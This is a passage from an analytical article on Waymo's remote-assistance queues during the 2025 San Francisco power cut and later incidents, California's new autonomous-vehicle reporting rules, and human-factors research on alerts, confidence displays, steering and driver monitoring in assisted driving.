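Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company and the leading US operator, uses remote assistants who answer requests from its cars but do not watch or drive them. The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. An available assistant with the right certification answers, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle, and the software can use or reject the advice. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before anyone answers.

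Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles. About half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

The number of assistants is little guide to how often the cars need help. If each request took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants were always busy, they would answer about one request for every three miles driven. The true rate could be anywhere below that. Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose it to Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its system performs, since the software resolves most of them alone. That is reasonable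 for normal driving, but a surge of requests can still leave cars blocking the road if they wait for answers.

The assistants' advice can also be wrong. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

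### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks an assistant for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days later, says that the company introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent a "concentrated spike" of requests. The resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

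Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie told the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck headed to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that her teams had cleared all the reported locations before 7 p.m. but had failed to inform him.

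SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Waymo's lawyer declined in January to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. Around the time of a city hearing in March, the Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages, and the county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the higher figures probably count stops, with some cars stalling more than once. If all the stoppages happened at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed.

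Most of the stalled cars eventually moved again without anyone coming to fetch them, but people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Accounts of the cause differ. Experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states that they had, but also reports that the company described its assistance system as overwhelmed. Both problems may have occurred, in different places or at different times. Smith suggested that the cars might instead have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request would not help until the car in front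 of it had moved.

A rough calculation suggests that a simple shortage of staff does not fully explain the backlog. At 30 seconds a request, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. One request for every crossing and every stoppage would have made about 8,600 requests, or roughly an hour's work, and Waymo kept its service running for at least two hours. The assistants also served other cities, and there may have been fewer of them in December than in February. Even so, a long backlog is hard to explain unless the requests came in bursts, took much longer than 30 seconds each, or needed assistants with a certification that few had.

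### How the queue grows

Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request. They can clear 40 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then waits 100/40, or 2.5 minutes, for an assistant.

| Requests a minute | Cars waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the next car | Time to clear the queue once requests fall to 20 a minute |
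|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost none | Almost none | – |
| 50 | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 80 | 400 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

Demand rises two and a half times from the first row to the second, but the effect on traffic is much greater. Each car stands still for three minutes instead of 30 seconds, which in the blocked lane above causes 36 times as much delay for the vehicles behind it.

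The congestion can then slow the assistants down, because a scene full of stuck vehicles takes longer to understand than an empty junction. If the average answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the 20 assistants clear about 27 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, the queue then grows by about 23 a minute instead of ten.

Twenty assistants would seem to be enough on an ordinary day. If 1,000 cars each send a request once in 50 minutes, an average of 20 requests arrive each minute, half of the 40 that the assistants can handle. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number arriving each minute has a standard deviation of about 4.5, the square root of 20, and more than 40 would arrive in only about one minute a month.

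In a power cut, the cars' problems are no longer independent. If every car meets dark signals and sends a request once every 20 minutes, demand rises to 50 requests a minute and stays there until the signals work again. Records of ordinary days don't show this surge. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projections of trips and mileage, to ensure adequate staffing. Such projections work well for a busy Friday evening, but they don't cover a substation fire, which needs separate planning.

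A larger fleet can make the problem worse because its operator needs proportionally fewer spare assistants to be equally safe on ordinary days. This is because chance variation grows more slowly than the fleet. The table compares two fleets with the same margin, measured in standard deviations.

| | 1,000 cars | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a minute on an ordinary day | 20 | 200 |
| Assistants | 20 | 132 |
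| Requests they can answer in a minute | 40 | 264 |
| Requests a minute in the power cut | 50 | 500 |
| Share of the fleet waiting after ten minutes | 10% | 24% |
| Wait for the next car | 2.5 minutes | 9 minutes |

The larger fleet is more efficient except when all its cars need help at once. The table somewhat overstates the queue, because a waiting car does not send new requests. It also assumes that the power cut affects every car, but Waymo's assistants serve several cities, so a local event affects only part of the fleet. If the power cut reached a third of the 10,000 cars, demand would be 300 requests a minute and the queue would grow by only 36 a minute. Sharing assistants between cities does not protect against a software fault that stops cars everywhere.

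After the power cut, Waymo mainly sought to reduce the number of requests. It announced a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and train more first responders. In the example with 20 assistants, if the cars could resolve half of their requests themselves, demand during the power cut would be 25 requests a minute and no lasting queue would form. The usual claim that Waymo's software resolves most requests before anyone answers may therefore have been least true during the power cut, when it mattered most.

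### Cars that advice could not move

On 4 July 2026, Waymos got stuck in San Francisco again, in traffic leaving a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) attributes the problem to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures, which left the cars with nowhere to go. Traffic lights and confirmation requests were apparently not the main problem. Some cars stood so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them.

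Reports differ on the number of cars involved. SlashGear reports around a dozen, while ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens. Nobody reported an injury, though one car drove over a lit firework. Human drivers were presumably stuck in that traffic as well, so the driverless cars did not cause all of the delay. But a remote assistant cannot recharge a battery, and a car that stops in a lane with a dead battery keeps delaying traffic after the crowd has left. Two weeks later, the mayor asked the state for standards on driverless vehicles at major events and in emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.

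When advice fails, somebody has to go to the car. Waymo has its own roadside crews and local towing partners, but police officers and firefighters often get there first. San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, held a hearing about this on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the power cut. In at least one case they were on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company took full responsibility for the communication gaps.

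Emergency services also moved stuck cars on more ordinary days. Blasting News (2026), a secondary source, reports at least six cases over several months in which police or firefighters had to drive or remove a Waymo. One happened in August 2025 on Interstate 280 at Redwood City, where a fire had slowed traffic. Remote assistance could not get the car through, and the highway patrol drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Carroll complained that first responders were becoming the company's default roadside assistance. Smith had similarly written in December that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin were effectively subsidising driverless vehicles.

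Each of the six cases took an officer or a fire crew away from an emergency, so the harm was greater than the small number suggests for a company that provides 400,000 rides a week. California has since set rules requiring companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to clear their vehicles from an active emergency zone within two minutes of an order, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports.

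### Crashes into stopped cars

Stopping can also lead to a crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Driverless Waymos probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
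| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Somebody ran into a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

The 48 rear-end crashes are not enough to show that Waymos stop too much. In 24 of them the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver should stop, and in 13 it was moving. A car that never caused a crash would still be in some, all of them caused by other people. To show that caution leads to rear-end crashes, one would have to compare how many Waymos have per mile with how many human drivers have in the same traffic.

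The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that 82 of the 186 crashes Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 happened while the Waymo car was stopped. More than 80% of the 186 crashes caused no apparent injury.

The individual reports are better evidence that some stops were mistakes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it in the next two minutes and 18 seconds. The driver of a Honda then tried to get round it and collided with a pickup truck. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, but the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

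The right action after a stop can also be hard to specify in advance. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot. It then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Two years earlier in San Francisco, a car from the rival company Cruise had made the opposite mistake by moving. After another driver knocked a woman into its path, it stopped and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their cars less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise crash.

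A couple of other rear-end crashes may have followed unnecessary braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have been there.

These mistakes have to be weighed against a low overall rate of crashes. Waymo estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Even if needless stops caused half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars did have, the cars would still be far safer by this measure than the drivers they replaced. Understanding AI says its own review is consistent with the company's figures. The Los Angeles Times reports that experts consider the current data limited by the conditions in which the cars operate.

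The comparison omits harm that does not involve a crash, so it leaves out the ambulance that lost 40 minutes and the fire truck in the mayor's message. Nobody has published an estimate of such harm that could be compared with the crashes avoided.

It is also uncertain how much of the safety benefit comes from a readiness to stop. Waymo attributes the benefit to software that does not get distracted, tired or drunk and keeps to the speed limit. A car could have all of these advantages and still cross a dark junction without asking for help. If they account for most of the benefit, Waymo could reduce needless stops without giving up much safety.

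### Driving on when the car should have stopped

In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways after its driverless cars kept going where they should have stopped or slowed down. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the company's permit on 11 November. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present.

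Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and later resumed the service. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until the company shows its corrections work. Waymo said the incident on US 101 caused no collision or injury. It also paused its freeway service in other states.

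A needless stop is a false alarm, and driving into a closed road is a miss. Reducing one kind of error need not increase the other here, because recognising a dark traffic light and recognising a construction zone are different tasks. Waymo's vehicles could plausibly be too cautious at dark traffic lights and not cautious enough at construction zones.

Remote assistance is also much less useful against misses. A car requests help only when its software flags uncertainty, which it may not do if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Doubling the number of assistants would not help in such a case, though it would shorten the queue of requests during a power cut.

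### What California now counts

Until 2026, California's main official measure of trouble was the disengagement report. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required a person to take over. Companies had to report disengagements only for vehicles they were testing, so Waymo's commercial service, which runs under a deployment permit, was exempt. Under rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, companies must instead report three kinds of event, depending on their permit, and the total miles their vehicles drive. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the definitions, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who must report what.

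| Event | Definition | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs retrieval or a human driver, either at the scene or remote | Companies testing without a driver, and Level 4 and 5 services open to the public |
| System failure | A malfunction prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis, and a person takes over | Companies testing with a driver, and Level 3 vehicles in public use |
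| Braking event | The vehicle loses at least 3 metres a second while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Companies testing, with or without a driver |

The DMV changed the rule because disengagement reports included routine and precautionary interventions, and it concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies had also argued that the old rule led to overreporting. The change makes sense for finding dangerous defects, but the new reports leave out most precautionary interventions, which can make a system inefficient.

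A stall that a remote assistant clears with advice would apparently not count as an immobilization, because the definition requires somebody to retrieve the vehicle or drive it. The DMV has adopted SAE's distinction between a remote driver, who drives, and a remote assistant, who only advises. The report form also calls for the number of minutes the vehicle stood before a person drove it, a figure that does not exist if nobody did. The Assembly's paper nevertheless gives the December power cut as an example of immobilization, though it notes that the cars ultimately completed their trips. Under the rule's wording, the 63 retrievals would probably count if the cars were in travel lanes, but the other 1,500 or so stoppages, about 96% of the total, would not.

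Whether a stop is counted does not depend on how long it lasts. The statistics include a car that a roadside worker drives away after five minutes, but not one that blocks a junction for 40 minutes until an assistant answers. The DMV can still ask a company about a specific incident, but only if it has heard about it. San Francisco's transportation authority warned in 2023 that emergency calls probably captured only a fraction of unplanned stops, because many happen late at night and few people would think to call 911 about them.

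The definition of a braking event also has gaps. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds, as in a typical Tesla complaint about phantom braking, decelerates at about 3.4 m/s², which is below the limit. A justified emergency stop for a child counts the same as a stop for a shadow, though companies must state what type of object triggered the braking. Commercial Level 4 services do not report braking events, so the data include none from the passenger service of the largest fleet on California's streets.

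Monthly reports on testing were due from 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports on commercial services by 30 September. The DMV does not appear to have published any yet. Once it does, dividing Waymo's immobilizations by its miles will give the first official immobilization rate for a commercial fleet in the state. Companies must also report, for each immobilization, whether the vehicle blocked an emergency crew and whether several of their vehicles stopped at the same time, which would help separate isolated breakdowns from events like the power cut.

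## Design changes that help, and what they cost

California now counts failures, but counting does not reduce them. Better sensors and software can reduce misses and false alarms together. Most other remedies make errors easier to notice, check or correct, but leave their number about the same. These remedies have drawbacks. For example, a display of the car's confidence gives the driver one more thing to watch.

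### Alerts that show how likely the danger is

A conventional alarm sounds the same for a near-certain danger and an unlikely one. A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels, such as an amber warning for possible danger and a red alarm for probable danger. The designer keeps the usual low threshold for the warning and adds a higher one for the alarm. The device gives as many alerts as before, but people can see which ones deserve more trust.

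In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts on people who did a tracking task while judging whether numbers on a display contained a signal. They concluded that such alerts can help people divide their attention and need not add to their mental load. However, only four people took part, and the alerts improved monitoring only when the tracking was difficult.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals and decided which containers of the finished product to repair. Over 100 containers, one system gave 68 red alarms. The other split the same number of alerts into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, and 14 of the 16 red alarms were true. Half of the participants could check a container before deciding.

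| What people did | Single-level alarm | Graded: amber warning | Graded: red alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on it, when they could not check | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked first, when they could | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Acted without checking, when they could check | 1% | 1% | 63% |

When people could not check, those with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but those with graded alerts checked less often, about 54 times per person instead of 63 (estimated from the percentages). People with graded alerts also completed more chemical orders, whether or not they could check.

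The drawback is that people tend to ignore the lower level. About 30 of the 100 containers were faulty, and more than half of those faults did not set off a red alarm, so someone who responded only to red would have missed them. The cry-wolf effect had shifted to the amber warnings, where it did less harm.

Other experiments found no benefit. Wickens and Colcombe had 12 student pilots do a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft on course to pass too close. Adding a middle level to the alert did not change their overall response time. It sped up responses when tracking was easy and slowed them when tracking was hard, the opposite of the 1988 result. The comparison was slightly biased against the graded alert, which by one of their calculations was worse at telling conflicts from safe passes (a d′ of 1.15 against 1.33). But Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments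 with such displays, also found that graded alerts did not offset the problems caused by a low threshold.

How an aid expresses its confidence seems to matter little. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) asked people whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave them its answer and its confidence, as a number, a rating or words. People did about equally well with each format, but much worse than if they had combined the aid's judgement with their own optimally. A related thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, found similar performance with graded and yes-or-no advice.

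These null results conflict with the plant experiment less than they seem to. People judging dots have only one task, so they cannot benefit from knowing which alerts they can safely deal with quickly. The pilots did have a second task, so their results are harder to reconcile with the plant experiment.

Raising the threshold may do as much good as adding a level. Suppose that 30% of items are faulty and that a device has a d′ of 1.7. With a low threshold, it catches 95% of the faults, and 46% of its alerts are true. If people match that share by responding to only 46% of the alerts, they act on 44% of the faults. A higher threshold reduces the share of faults the device catches to 75% but raises the share of true alerts to 68%. People who match then act on 51% of the faults, and people who answer every alert act on 75%.

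A manufacturer may still avoid a higher alert threshold, because investigators can trace a miss to the device more easily than they can trace an ignored alert to earlier false alarms.

### Showing how sure the car is

Some experimental displays continuously show the car's confidence in its automation, so that the driver can prepare before the automation reaches its limit. As confidence falls in snow or at worn lane markings, the driver has a reason to look up and hold the wheel.

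Two driving-simulator studies showed drivers how uncertain the automation was and found opposite effects on trust. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues used a simple human-like symbol, which raised both trust and situation awareness, according to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026). Helldin and colleagues showed the car's confidence as seven bars in the instrument cluster. Their drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less.

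Lower trust is appropriate when the automation is about to fail, and the display is meant to help drivers take control sooner. But a driver who sees two bars out of seven cannot tell whether the uncertainty comes from a lost lane line or a possible pedestrian.

A confidence display also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. In a silent failure, the display may show high confidence when the system is wrong. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied displays that might still help in such cases by showing what the car has detected and its planned path. If the windscreen display shows no box around a pedestrian, the driver can infer that the car has not detected the pedestrian.

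The study had 48 drivers in four groups of 12. Each driver faced six silent failures on one simulated drive. In one of these failures, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car and the automation did not react.

| Display | Effect on drivers compared with no display |
|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | Awareness rose by 0.6 points (7 was the highest score, 5.2 the average) |
| Planned path | Trust rose by 16 points (the average was 46) |
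| Boxes and path together | Trust rose by 21 points, awareness did not rise significantly |

Drivers were less aware when shown both kinds of information than when shown boxes alone. They took over in 186 of the 218 failures analysed, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Darkness and hidden hazards had much larger effects. Drivers with greater awareness took over more often, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the displays helped indirectly. The experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so it may have missed a direct benefit.

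The rise in trust from showing drivers the planned path is more troubling, because the car failed six times in one drive, and in some of those failures the path ran straight into the hazard. A manufacturer that judges a display by how much drivers like or trust it could choose one that does not improve safety.

Other research also suggests that more explanation can be worse. In earlier work reviewed in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, showing the car's own planned path increased trust, but adding the predicted paths of other road users made the display more mentally demanding. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), people used explanations to learn to follow a racing line, and unclear spoken instructions seemed to burden them more than the amount of information did.

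### Fewer modes and clearer signals

The two direct remedies for mode confusion are to remove modes and to make mode changes obvious. Removing a mode also removes every combination that contains it. If ten subsystems have four modes each, cutting one mode from each reduces the number of combinations from just over a million to about 59,000. But each mode usually exists for a reason. For example, when air traffic control tells a pilot to climb at a certain rate, the pilot needs a mode that holds that rate.

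In a car, the most deceptive combination is speed control that continues after steering assistance has stopped. A designer could prevent this by making both functions stop together. If the car then slows at 1 m/s², it loses about 4.5 mph in two seconds, which the driver can feel without looking at a display. However, the car would also slow slightly each time the lane markings fade, even when it doesn't need to, and drivers would lose cruise control on roads where the car cannot find the lane.

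Making the signal clearer keeps the extra function. Wickens and Colcombe's experiment gives some indirect evidence of what such a signal needs. Pilots responded as fast to a visual alert in some trials as to a spoken alert in others. The visual alert lit up the whole border of the traffic display, so pilots could see it while looking elsewhere. A small icon that changes colour is much easier to miss. But in the second experiment, there was some evidence that spoken alerts drew pilots' attention away from flying as false alerts became more common.

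The right signal depends on how often the car has to give it. At the average speed in AAA's Los Angeles test, the hands-on cars switched off steering or speed control about once an hour, and few drivers would object to a loud chime at that rate. The hands-off cars prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel about every 16 minutes. A chime for every prompt would be more annoying, and drivers might learn to respond without checking what had changed. Separate thresholds for switching on and off can also stop the assistance from switching repeatedly, and setting off a string of signals, when lane markings come and go.

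### Steering without switching the system off

Some cars switch off lane centring as soon as the driver steers. A driver who wants to move slightly away from a lorry must either steer and then turn the system back on, or stay where the system keeps the car. Cooperative steering lets the driver adjust the car's position within the lane while the assistance stays on.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow cooperative steering, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop lane centring when the driver steers. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car from the same maker as their own. One video showed a clear road, another showed the car passing a pickup whose trailer was touching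 the lane line, and the most alarming showed the pickup and trailer weaving in and out of their lane.

| Situation | Owners with cooperative steering who would steer to one side | Owners with cooperative steering who would keep their hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About as likely |
| Steady pickup and trailer | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup and trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

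The percentages are relative differences between them and owners of the other two systems. The practical importance of these differences depends on the underlying rates, which the summary does not give. A 48% reduction could mean that the share of owners who would keep their hands off the wheel beside the weaving trailer falls from 50% to 26%, or from 4% to about 2%.

Each pair of systems in the survey includes one that allows hands-free driving and one that requires hands on the wheel, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain the result. But owners chose their cars, and only two makers represent each kind of steering. Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in many ways that affect how they drive. Owners with cooperative steering were also more willing to steer on the clear road, where they had no need to. The system may have encouraged this habit, or they may have had it before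 they bought the car.

The answers also describe what people say they would do, and a person watching a video risks nothing by claiming to be careful. A stronger test would give randomly chosen drivers the same car, with cooperative steering switched on or off in the software, and film what they do. IIHS calls the link plausible and acknowledges that the difference could have many causes.

The survey also points to a risk of mode confusion, because owners tended to believe that their system kept helping after they steered, even when it did not. A Tesla driver has to reactivate the system after steering. Super Cruise can resume by itself, but only after the driver returns to the centre of the lane and stops steering, and sometimes after a delay. If a driver nudges the wheel and lets go too soon, the car may therefore have nobody steering it.

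Cooperative steering would make the car work the way these owners already believe it does, which is easier than changing their belief. But the software has to tell a small adjustment from a real attempt to take over. If it treats a swerve around debris as an adjustment, it may steer against the driver just when the driver needs full control.

### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring addresses the inattention that develops when automation seldom needs help. Sensors in the steering wheel detect the driver's hands, and a camera can track their eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder, then a stronger one. Some systems eventually lock the driver out by switching off and preventing a restart for a while.

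Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only partial evidence of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message or look at the road while thinking about something else. But hands-off spells were shorter after the Volvo's second update, which suggests that stronger reminders may at least keep hands on the wheel.

The monitor can also raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is inattentive in 2% of ten-second periods, and that the monitor catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the attentive periods. In an hour, the driver gets about 6.5 correct reminders and 7 false ones. This is why an attentive driver can find even an accurate monitor irritating.

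Owners are more tolerant of reminders and lockouts than one might expect. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist. Some who had received reminders found them annoying, but the vast majority thought they were helpful and felt safer with them. A slim majority of those who had been through a lockout found it irritating, but after the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

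These answers probably overstate how acceptable monitoring is, because the survey covered only regular users and so missed people who had given up on a system because of its reminders. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) partly avoids this problem by describing a broader survey of more than 1,000 drivers. A majority said they would be comfortable with a wheel sensor, a camera on their hands or a camera on their face, though many of them had presumably never received such reminders from a car.

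Monitoring did not stop drivers from overestimating their cars. In the survey of regular users, 53% of those with Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating the car as self-driving. ProPILOT Assist was the only one of the three without a lockout and the only one with cooperative steering. The systems also differed in their marketing and their owners' ages, so the comparison does not show that lockouts cause overconfidence. It does suggest that a strict monitor cannot make up for a design and a name that encourage people to stop driving.

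About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout, which is another kind of mode confusion. A real lockout returns control to a driver who has just ignored several warnings, so the system needs a safe way to slow or stop the car if that driver still does not respond.

### Restricting where the system works

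Manufacturers can also limit a feature to roads and weather it handles well, as they do by allowing hands-off driving only on mapped highways. This prevents failures in difficult conditions, but it creates a handover between car and driver at each boundary.

Consider a 60-mile trip with 50 miles of good highway in five stretches and ten miles of harder road between them. Suppose the system fails silently once in 1,000 miles on the highway and once in 20 miles on the harder road. Restricting the system to the highway reduces the expected number of silent failures per trip from 0.55 to 0.05, but the driver also has five announced handovers.

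If the driver misses one silent failure in ten, the restriction prevents 0.05 missed failures per trip. It makes the trip safer only if the driver misses fewer than one in 100 of the announced handovers. That seems achievable, because the car's map shows where the highway section ends, so the car can warn the driver in advance. At 30 metres a second, a warning 15 seconds ahead gives the driver 450 metres to prepare. A restriction that depends on something less predictable, such as heavy rain, allows less notice.

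Restrictions also make the feature less useful, and may most inconvenience the people who would have used it carefully. Restrictions are therefore easiest to justify when the excluded conditions cause many failures but make up little of the driving.

### Errors people can foresee

A designer with limited time may have to choose between reducing the number of errors and making the remaining ones predictable. The more reliable system is not always the better choice. Suppose two aids each do 100 tasks, and a person has time to check 20 of each aid's tasks and catches 90% of the errors in those 20.

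| | Errors scattered at random | Errors only in 20 recognisable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 95% | 90% |
| Errors made | 5 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 0.9 | 9 |
| Errors left | 4.1 | 1 |

One aid makes twice as many errors as the other, but about a quarter as many go uncorrected. To leave as few uncorrected with the aid that makes fewer errors, the person would have to check about 89 tasks instead of 20.

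Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment is good evidence that people can use information about how reliable each alert is. Both of their alarm systems distinguished good containers from bad equally well and gave the same number of alerts. The graded version differed only in showing which alerts were more likely to be wrong, and people using it made fewer bad decisions or had more time for other work. But because the labels identified those alerts for them, the experiment does not show that people can learn a pattern of errors for themselves, as the aviation and defence operators Loft observed had done.

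Raising average reliability, by contrast, may not change people's behaviour. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes with spoken warnings or warning sounds, some of which were false alarms. They ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. This result is not typical, since earlier studies found that people do better as reliability rises, but it shows that engineers cannot count on users to notice an improvement and rely on the system more.

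Predictable errors can leave drivers unprepared when the pattern changes. A driver who has learned that a car struggles at motorway exits will relax elsewhere, which is sensible until a software update fixes the exits and introduces a new weakness in tunnels. The update might raise average reliability and still make the driver less safe for a few weeks, so manufacturers have a reason to tell owners what has changed and to avoid needlessly changing where errors occur.

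### What European rules require

UN Regulation 171 makes some of these remedies conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems". These systems correspond to SAE Level 2, according to CLEPA, an association of car-parts suppliers that contributed to the regulation. The regulation entered into force on 22 September 2024, according to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) in the Official Journal of the European Union.

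The regulation covers how a system behaves when it reaches its limits, how it detects that the driver has disengaged and how it responds if the driver is unavailable. It therefore treats driver monitoring as part of the system. A March 2026 proposal would revise, among other things, the rules on all three subjects and the criteria for deciding whether a driver is looking at the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

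Regulators have meanwhile moved towards letting the systems do more. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted draft amendments on hands-off driving and on manoeuvres that the system starts itself, and sent them to a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but objected that the extensions might bring assistance too close to automated driving, into the unsafe range between the two.

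A further proposal, from April 2026, would let systems omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports. This would spare attentive drivers many reminders but leave them little time to react if the steering fails. At 130 km/h, a car that continues straight in the gentle bend described earlier reaches the lane line in about one second, and a driver with their hands in their lap needs part of that second to reach the wheel.

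Drivers may not want all of these features. In the survey of more than 1,000 drivers, more preferred hands-on lane centring than hands-free, and drivers overwhelmingly preferred to start lane changes themselves.

Safety ratings also put pressure on manufacturers. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, began grading assisted driving in 2020. It scores driver engagement as well as technical performance, so a capable system can lose marks for letting its driver disengage. IIHS also rates safeguards and tests whether a system allows cooperative steering. Ratings can reward good design that the law does not require, but manufacturers can ignore them.

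### Releasing a feature early or holding it back

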